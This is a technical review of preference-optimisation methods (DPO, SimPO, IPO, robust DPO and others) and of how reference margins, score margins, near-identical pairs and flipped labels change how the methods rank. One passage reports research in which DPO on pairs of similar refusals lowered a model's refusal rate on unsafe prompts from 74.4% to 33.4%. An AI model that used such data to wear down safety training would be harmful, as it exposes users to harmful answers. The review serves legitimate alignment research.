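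ORPO and RRHF are a stronger candidate for a reversal. Under Meng's judge, they are the only pair whose order reverses in both model families, with ORPO ahead in Base and RRHF ahead in Instruct. Under Yoon's judge, the reversal is larger with Mistral, where ORPO leads by 6.0 points in Base (more than three standard errors) and trails by 4.0 in Instruct (slightly under two). But the reversal disappears with Llama 3, where ORPO leads in both settings.

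The clearest reversal on Arena-Hard is between DPO and CPO. With Mistral, DPO leads 10.4 to 6.9 in Base but trails 16.3 to 22.6 in Instruct, and each gap is at least about two standard errors. Length is a likely cause, because CPO's answers are on average 50% longer than SimPO's and Arena-Hard doesn't adjust for length. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw scores show the same reversal, but DPO leads in both Mistral settings on the length-controlled scores. The reversal doesn't appear with Llama 3, where DPO leads in both settings on Arena-Hard.

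Even a solid reversal here wouldn't show that the source of the responses caused it, because the starting model and the labeller changed too. The starting model alone could matter a great deal, since Sun and colleagues found that the same change of source had opposite effects on two models. A cleaner test would train the same starting model separately on each set of responses, with the same labeller and the same rule for forming pairs.

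### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

If another model wrote the chosen response, the reference model may give it a much lower probability than the rejected one. In pair 1 of the audit's invented dataset, the chosen response has 320 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, for a total of −384. The rejected response has 180 tokens with an average of −0.5, for a total of −90. The reference model's margin, the chosen total minus the rejected total, is −294.

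DPO measures only the improvement on that margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, an improvement of 50 reduces the pair's weight to 0.007, so the pair has almost no further effect on training even though the policy's own margin is still −244. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* calculates how far perfect training would move the margin. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers the chosen response, then

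$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last term is about 14, so perfect training would reverse the order if the reference margin were −10, but not if it were −294. In practice, DPO rarely reversed the reference model's order. The paper tested released models after preference training and found that most gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. A Zephyr model trained with DPO did so in 42% of pairs using summed log-probabilities and 54% using averages.

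A negative reference margin isn't necessarily a fault, because longer responses nearly always have lower total probabilities and DPO's objective is designed to keep the policy near the reference model. The share of pairs that a policy orders correctly is also an unreliable measure of quality. It rose and fell with the win rate while the policy was close to the reference model, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far enough from it.

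A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama 3 8B, and even the version trained with SimPO preferred the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. SFT on the chosen responses may not help much, since *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that it didn't significantly improve how models rank the chosen and rejected responses. The benefit that Xu and colleagues saw from extra SFT therefore probably had another cause.

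To fix this, Yuan and colleagues replace negative reference margins with zero and leave positive ones alone. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference margin is −3 and the policy has reached −1. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12, and the modified loss gives it 0.73. At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the weights would be 0.45 and 0.52, so the change matters mainly for pairs with much larger margins, such as pair 1. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on chat benchmarks. Their method is called HyPO, like Song's, but it doesn't sample from the policy.

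This mechanism suggests that DPO should do worse relative to methods without a reference model as negative reference margins become larger and more common. A direct test would vary those margins and compare DPO with SimPO on each version of the data. Meng's settings allow a rougher test, because two responses from the starting model, as in the Instruct setting, should have more similar probabilities per token than two from different outside models. If the mechanism explained much of SimPO's lead over DPO, that lead should be smaller in the Instruct setting. The lead fell from 6.4 points to 5.3 with Mistral but rose from 3.8 to 4.4 with Llama 3, and both changes are well within sampling error.

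## Score margins and near-identical pairs

Some preference pairs match a good response with a terrible one, and others match it with one that is almost as good. The size of this difference moves DPO's scores by several points and changes which value of $\beta$ works best. It hasn't been shown to reverse the ranking of two preference-training algorithms, mainly because most of the experiments use only DPO. One experiment does imply a reversal between DPO and plain imitation of the chosen responses. When the two responses in a pair are too similar, DPO can also lower its loss while making the chosen response less likely.

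### Three quantities called a margin

Suppose GPT-4 scores the two responses in pair A 9 and 8, and the two in pair B 9 and 2, so the score margins are 1 and 7. Suppose also that, partway through training, the policy's log-probabilities are the same for both pairs. In each pair, the chosen response's log-probability is 4 higher than under the reference model and the rejected response's is 2 lower, so $h = 6$. The average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one.

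| | Pair A (9 and 8) | Pair B (9 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 1 | 7 |
| DPO's implicit margin, β = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SimPO's implicit margin, β = 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SimPO's target margin γ, set by the developer | 1 | 1 |
| Weight under DPO | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Weight under SimPO | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Weight under DPO with an offset of half the score margin | 0.48 | 0.95 |

DPO and SimPO weight the two pairs equally because the annotator's scores only decide which response counts as chosen.

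Binary labels can still carry some information about strength of preference, since DPO's best implicit margin grows with the share of annotators who prefer the chosen response. But most datasets have one label per pair, so the policy can learn that share only from disagreements among similar pairs.

Margin-aware losses use the scores directly. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes ODPO, which adds an offset because some preferences are stronger than others. The last row of the table shows a simple version, which subtracts half the score margin inside $\sigma$. Pair B then needs a much larger implicit margin before its weight shrinks. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) trains the implicit margin to match a rescaled score margin. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents RPO as a response to DPO ignoring scores.

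Both approaches depend on accurate scores. In the audit's invented dataset, the six-token non-answer with a false top score had the widest margin, so an offset would give that pair the most weight. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes shrinking the updates on pairs with uncertain labels.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) models preference strength without scores. It replaces the fixed $\beta$ with a distribution learned during training and averages $\sigma(\beta h)$ over it. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points over DPO on Pythia 2.8B. However, every pair shares the same distribution, so any two pairs with the same $h$ still get equal weight.

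### The best β depends on the gap

*$\beta$-DPO* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) trained Pythia models on two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version was the original dataset. The "high gap" version kept the chosen responses but replaced each rejected response with one from an SFT Pythia 2.8B model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate on the low-gap pairs from about 42% to 33%, but a higher $\beta$ improved its win rate on the high-gap pairs. A rival method with a steady 38% win rate on the low-gap pairs would therefore lose to DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and beat it at $\beta = 0.5$. If researchers use one $\beta$ for both datasets, DPO could win on one and lose on the other only because that $\beta$ suits the first.

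This reversal is between two settings of DPO rather than two algorithms. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the score margin, because the new rejected responses were both worse and from a different source. Every high-gap pair contains a dataset response and a Pythia response, so a policy could learn to tell them apart by style.

Wu and colleagues' own method, β-DPO, adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of training pairs:

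$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit margin, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $M_0 = 1$ and $\bar M = 2$, the batch gets $\beta = 0.15$. The standard version uses the policy's own probabilities rather than annotator scores, so it responds to how easily the policy separates a pair, which may differ from how much better the chosen response is.

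Mixing the two versions of the data changed the size of the method's lead but not the order.

| Share of high-gap pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed β | 50.2 | 50.6 | 48.0 | 29.2 |
| DPO with β adjusted per batch | 57.7 | 56.2 | 51.3 | 34.9 |
| Lead | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

The same adjustment can change how DPO compares with SimPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 3.9 points of length-controlled win rate but β-DPO by only 1.0. When Wu and colleagues gave SimPO an adjustable $\beta$ too, it led β-DPO by 2.7 points.

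### Choosing the rejected response by its score

Developers who sample several responses from the policy usually take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this rule fails when there are many samples. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of four models, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They then kept seven responses per prompt: the minimum, the maximum, and those nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model with DPO, one for each type of pair.

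A smaller follow-up with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 23.8 before training.

| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

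Very narrow margins did worst, and the widest did worse than moderate ones. Xiao and colleagues call a rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ crucial, but when the chosen response was the maximum, rejected responses at $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$ and $\mu$ gave results within a point of one another, which is less than the benchmark's sampling error. Avoiding the narrowest and widest margins seems to matter more than the exact choice between them.

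Their explanation for the drop at the minimum mixes up the reward model's score margin with DPO's implicit reward margin. They put the reward model's scores into $\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ and note that it flattens as the difference grows. In DPO's loss, those terms are implicit rewards, so a large score margin doesn't directly flatten the loss. The training loss was lowest on the pairs of extremes, though, which suggests that they were unusually easy for the policy to separate.

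The value of $\beta$ may also have contributed to the drop. Xiao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for all 21 Llama 3 Instruct datasets, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a low $\beta$ works poorly when gaps are wide. Retuning $\beta$ for each pairing would show how much of the drop remains.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the choice of pairs mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. When both methods were trained on the extremes of 400 samples, SimPO scored 44.6 and DPO 42.0. Switching DPO to rejected responses at $\mu - 2\sigma$ raised its score to 49.1. Comparing this run with the SimPO run would put DPO ahead by 4.5 points, but the two runs used different data. Xiao and colleagues didn't train SimPO on the better pairs, so their results don't show whether it would still beat DPO on them.

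### Is it the contrast or the chosen response?

Pairs with a wider score margin often have a better chosen response too, which could explain much of the margin's benefit. Pan, Cai and colleagues separated the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). They started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model, collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and averaged results over three training runs.

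On UltraFeedback prompts, when the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.6 to 36.5. When the rejected response was always the worst one, changing the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5.

These comparisons still change the margin along with the quality, so Pan and colleagues also built datasets that held one of them roughly fixed.

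| What changed | Mean score of chosen response | Mean score margin | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, at a wide margin | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Quality, at a narrow margin | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 | 7.1 |
| Margin, with the better chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 | 1.4 |
| Margin, with the other high-quality set | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 | 0.8 |

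The second and fourth rows are the most informative. One raises the quality of the chosen responses and the other widens the margin, each by about three points on the reward model's scale. Raising quality added 7.1 points, while widening the margin added only 0.8. The paper also attributes gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to the margin in another comparison labelled as holding quality constant, but the chosen responses there weren't equally good, so the smaller figures are more reliable.

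Pan and colleagues support this with a formula. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises DPO's loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, this policy is exactly $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, but that limit depends on $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, so the probability of a response 1.2 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones rises about sixfold relative to a response equally common in both. The policy can then go well beyond the chosen responses in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones.

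### Gains from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this overshoot in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using the number of bold section headings as a deliberately trivial measure of quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on responses with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings beat two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed reduced the count to 1.1.

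The effect also appears with ordinary response quality. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than the Llama models they wanted to train. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used, on pairs of responses from small models, always choosing the larger model's response instead of using a judge.

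| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 | 32.8 |

These results can mostly be reconciled with Pan's, although they seem to contradict them. Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen model in all 21 possible ways and found two thresholds. Performance rose with the average score margin up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. It also rose with the quality of the chosen responses until they were about as good as the starting model's own, after which better ones added little. Pan's narrow-margin datasets may already have been above the margin threshold, and Pan's low-quality chosen responses may have been below the quality threshold. This would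 explain why widening the margin barely helped while improving the chosen responses helped so much.

The two papers used different scoring scales, so this explanation is untested. An easy check would be to score Tülu's own answers with Pan's reward model. The explanation may also be incomplete, because Pan's scores still rose when the chosen response went from second-best to best.

Training on pairs with a positive average margin doesn't always improve a model. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) paired responses from Gemma 2 9B with responses from the weaker Mistral 7B and trained Llama 3.2 1B on them. When a reward model chose the better response in each pair, the length-controlled win rate rose from 14.2 to 20.0. When Gemma's response was always the chosen one, the win rate fell from 14.2 to 10.3. Both datasets contained the same responses, and Gemma's were better on average, but the reward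 model preferred Mistral's in roughly 30% of pairs. Huang and Goyal found that the model trained to always prefer Gemma's responses had picked up Gemma's style, such as its emojis.

The Qwen experiments also imply that the ranking of DPO and SFT on the chosen responses can reverse. Geng and colleagues found that SFT on the 72B model's responses improved Tülu, and that DPO usually improved it more. But when the rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model, DPO left Tülu worse than before training, so SFT on the same chosen responses would have done better. On those two datasets, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. The starting model, prompts and chosen responses stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of which model generated the rejected responses. However, the reversal covers one starting model and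 only two of the 21 datasets, and it doesn't show how DPO ranks against SimPO or KTO.

### How DPO can make the chosen response less likely

If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 15, then $h = 10$ and DPO's loss is lower, but the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses.

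Similar responses make displacement more likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The model summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector. To widen the gap between two tokens' scores, training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose the model is learning to prefer "No" to "Never", each vector has only two numbers, and the difference between the two tokens' vectors is (1, 0).

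| Token | Vector | Change in score when the hidden state moves by (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −2 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The two negative words share most of their meaning, so training on the difference between them reinforces something other than that shared meaning.

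Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. For each of ten prompts, they trained OLMo 1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" on that prompt alone. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. They report similar findings with IPO, so replacing DPO's logistic loss with a squared one doesn't remove the problem.

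Training on pairs of similar responses can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of that probability moved to harmful answers.

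### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop the chosen response from losing probability. It adds a penalty that applies only when the policy gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta h - \beta\lambda \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

For the pair above, with falls of 5 and 15, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the value inside $\sigma$ is 1.0 under DPO, which gives a weight of 0.27. Under DPO-Positive, it is $1.0 - 2.5 = -1.5$, which gives a weight of 0.82. While the penalty applies, the DPO-Positive loss also pushes the chosen response up $1 + \lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

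Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the penalty keeps the chosen response's likelihood from falling but doesn't require it to rise. A policy can leave that likelihood unchanged and still lower the loss by making the rejected response ever less likely.

The evidence that DPO-Positive's advantage depends on edit distance is weak. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that DPO-Positive outperforms DPO, particularly when the edit distance is small. By that account, edit distance changes the size of DPO-Positive's lead but not which method is better. Cho and colleagues compared the two methods on standard UltraFeedback pairs without varying the edit distance. On IFEval, DPO-Positive scored 26.5 to DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 72.5 to DPO's 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each score comes from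 a single run on 541 instructions, so neither difference is meaningful.

ComPO also targets pairs that are hard for the model to distinguish. Its lead over DPO was similarly uncertain and depended on the benchmark and judge.

### A better predictor than edit distance

Edit distance turned out to be a poor guide to displacement. Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's hidden states for the two responses. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

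$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the first term is a dot product. A higher score means that the model represents the responses more similarly. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset, so it could be added to step 6 of the audit.

Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score and used DPO to train models on five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They repeated this with pairs sorted by edit distance. For every model, subsets with higher CHES scores caused larger falls in the log-probability of the chosen responses, while the lowest-scoring subset caused a rise. Edit distance didn't predict the falls, and the chosen responses became more likely in most of the edit-distance subsets.

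CHES depends partly on response length. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, the score would equal $T_w(T_l - T_w)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the token counts of the chosen and rejected responses. A 200-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one would score +40,000, and swapping the lengths would give −80,000. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Displacement could therefore have contributed to DPO's collapse when Lu and colleagues used it on pairs whose chosen response was always shorter. The length-normalised version of the score is better for separating similarity from length.

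Razin and colleagues used that version to filter the pairs in the refusal experiment. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised refusals instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to DPO's loss and keeping all the pairs also raised refusals, but by less. DPO with an SFT term therefore clearly beat plain DPO on the unfiltered pairs. Plain DPO no longer lowered refusals on the filtered pairs, so this lead would probably shrink there, and it might reverse. None of the reported runs combined the SFT term with filtering.

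Other researchers deliberately make the two responses similar. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduces CLAIR, in which a stronger model makes small improvements to the policy's own response. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one, so most of the differences between them should be improvements. Huang and Goyal's results also favour similar pairs. Across their datasets, DPO's gains had a correlation of −0.51 with edit distance and 0.43 with the reward model's score margin. A ratio that rises with the score margin and falls with differences in wording and log-probability had a stronger correlation than either, at 0.59.

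These findings conflict less with Razin's than they seem to. The average edit distance in Huang and Goyal's main datasets was between 370 and 542 tokens, so their pairs were far from identical. And a small revision that corrects an error gives the policy something to learn, whereas two refusals in slightly different words give it almost nothing. Near-identical pairs can be of either kind, so a comparison of DPO with DPO-Positive would need to vary response similarity while holding the score margin fixed.

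## Wrong, repeated and unbalanced labels

Wrong labels can greatly change how methods rank. In one experiment that raised the share of flipped labels and held the data, model and settings fixed, iterative DPO fell from first of six methods to last. The number of labels per pair could also change rankings in favour of IPO, and the balance of good and bad examples could change them in favour of KTO, but there is less evidence for these effects.

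### What flipped labels do to DPO's loss

Suppose annotators flip a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random. If $h$ is the policy's margin in favour of the response that is really better, DPO's average loss on a pair is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\big] + \varepsilon\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta h)\big]$$

This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows if all labels are correct, but with errors it reaches a minimum at $\beta h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are wrong. The errors weaken the preference that DPO learns without reversing it.

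Two well-known corrections need an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Write $L(h)$ for the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, with $h$ now computed from the label as given:

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)L(h) + \varepsilon L(-h), \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(h) - \varepsilon L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO, from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, assumes each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so it stops widening a pair's margin at a finite target. Its loss adds a term for the flipped label, which *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) subtracts instead. Averaged over random flips, the robust loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. If DPO gives a pair a gradient weight of $w$, conservative DPO gives it $w - \varepsilon$ and robust DPO gives it $w + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$.

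The table uses one example pair, on which the policy already favours the better response, with $\beta h = 1$. The average push is the mean weight towards the better response, with weights from flipped labels counted as negative.

| Loss | Correct label: loss, weight | Flipped label: loss, weight | Average loss | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, no noise | 0.31, 0.27 | – | 0.31 | 0.27 |
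| DPO, 20% noise | 0.31, 0.27 | 1.31, 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Conservative DPO, 20% noise | 0.51, 0.07 | 1.11, 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO, 20% noise | −0.02, 0.60 | 1.65, 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Robust DPO recovers the clean values exactly. Conservative DPO corrects in the wrong direction. The noise has already lowered the best value of $\beta h$ to 1.39, and conservative DPO lowers it further, to 0.75. At $\beta h = 1$, it therefore trains the policy to reduce $\beta h$.

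By Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, robust DPO at noise rate $\varepsilon$ needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or about 3 times as many at 20% noise, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Its gradient weight on each pair also never falls below $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, so training keeps moving the policy toward every label, including the wrong ones. The errors cancel only if the policy learns what similar pairs have in common instead of memorising each one.

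### Rankings as noise rises

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, relabelled HH-RLHF with a reward model and then flipped 30% or 45% of the labels. They trained Pythia 2.8B on about 4,700 prompts and judged the results with the same reward model. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds, using a separate preference model trained on the same labels to pick the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. Two of the offline methods also use a separate model. d-DPO fits the policy's implicit margins to the model's score differences, and DP3O, the paper's own method, mixes the original labels with the model's estimated probabilities.

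The table averages each method's win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| d-DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Robust DPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |

At 30% noise, iterative DPO improved with each round, from 40.9 to 54.4, but at 45% it got worse with each round, from 19.3 to 11.3. With 2,500 test prompts, the sampling error is about one point, so iterative DPO's decline is far too large to be chance. Iterative DPO relies on the preference model for every new label, so a bad model can keep giving it wrong labels. Methods that sample from the policy usually beat offline ones, but this result suggests that they need a usable labeller to do so.

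Robust DPO loses to plain DPO by 5.0 points without added noise, wins by 5.9 at 30% noise, and roughly ties at 45%. This is also a reversal, but much of it is due to the settings. Zhang and colleagues assumed a 30% error rate for both corrections throughout, which was right only at the 30% noise level. Robust DPO is identical to DPO when the assumed rate is zero, so tuning that rate could have avoided the loss without added noise. The near-tie at 45% fits the bound above, by which 4,700 such labels are worth only about 47 clean ones.

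*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did tune the assumed error rate at each noise level. Two models were trained on two datasets, and GPT-5 compared their outputs with the SFT model's on 1,000 prompts. Each cell gives the win rates of DPO, IPO and robust DPO, in that order.

| Model and data | No added noise | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
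|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 / 85.6 / 88.0 | 80.4 / 89.3 / 89.3 | 69.8 / 80.0 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 72.2 / 86.5 / 85.9 | 64.6 / 80.3 / 83.5 | 56.1 / 69.3 / 77.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 / 71.7 / 78.8 | 68.2 / 68.7 / 72.9 | 58.2 / 63.3 / 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 / 82.1 / 84.3 | 65.4 / 78.9 / 72.4 | 54.5 / 67.1 / 70.2 |

Robust DPO beats DPO in all twelve cells, even without added noise. This may be due to the tuning and to errors already in the original human labels. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping 20% or 40% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 35% or 45%.

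In the third row, IPO trails DPO by 3.7 points without added noise but leads by 5.1 at 40% added noise. The change in the lead is about three standard errors, which makes this one of the better-supported reversals between two standard algorithms. But the reversal appears in only one of the four rows. Wang and colleagues also list no search over $\beta$ for either method, and the same $\beta$ has different effects in the two losses.

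The last row is another reason for caution, because robust DPO leads IPO by 2.2 points, then trails it by 6.5, then leads it by 3.1. A steady effect of noise is unlikely to produce that pattern, so differences between training runs or settings probably matter more than the sampling error suggests.

Wang and colleagues' own loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO), had the highest average for both models. It replaces DPO's loss with

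$$-\log\frac{e^{\beta h}+a}{e^{\beta h}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed error rate. If the policy strongly disagrees with a label, with $\beta h = -5$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99. UDPO with $\eta = 0.2$ gives it 0.02, in effect assuming that the label is wrong. The method also tolerates too high an estimate of the noise, at least in theory. The risk is that it will ignore correct labels on pairs the policy finds hard.

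With Qwen on HH-RLHF, adding 40% noise also cut DPO's lead over GRPO from 20 points to 10. GRPO sampled only two responses per prompt, so these runs are weak evidence of how well it can perform.

The ranking can also depend on when training stops. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1.

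| Training steps | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

At 400 steps, IPO and conservative DPO both appear to handle noise better than DPO, but at 200 or 1,000 steps the opposite appears true. The experiment includes a clean-label score only for DPO (0.99), so it can't show whether noise changed the ranking.

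### One label per pair

When each pair has only one label, every preference in the dataset looks certain. DPO's margin can then grow without limit, while IPO's stops at its target, $h = \frac{1}{2\tau}$.

Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one of which always wins, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5. DPO's best policy always chooses the winner, while IPO's chooses it with probability $\sigma\big(\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)$, which is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$. IPO therefore restrains the policy only if $\tau$ is large enough.

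They then trained policies over three responses, with one label for each of the three pairs. DPO converged on the response that won both of its comparisons whatever the value of $\tau$, but strongly regularised IPO did not. Real data may more often have the opposite problem, where a response appears once and loses. DPO's best policy gives that response a probability of zero.

IPO also has a finite target when labels conflict. With $\tau = 0.1$, flipping 20% of labels at random lowers the margin that minimises its loss from 5 to 3. For DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and the same share of flipped labels, the loss-minimising margin is about 14 if conflicting labels average out. If the policy instead memorises each pair, DPO keeps widening the margin on the wrong labels too.

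Zhang and colleagues found that a DPO-style model, which expresses preferences through its token probabilities, completely memorised randomly flipped labels. A model with the same backbone and a separate reward output stayed at chance. This supports another part of Azar's argument, that a separate reward model protects RLHF because it does not fit the labels perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward function as a source of regularisation that DPO loses.

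The toy experiments exaggerate how far ordinary training would go. They ran for 18,000 steps with nine examples per step, so the policy saw each of the three pairs about 54,000 times, while Wang and colleagues' models saw each pair three times. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. If updates otherwise have similar effects, doubling the training when the margin is already large adds only about 7 to $h$ at $\beta = 0.1$. A short run may therefore never approach the end point of the loss, which is what "without limit" describes.

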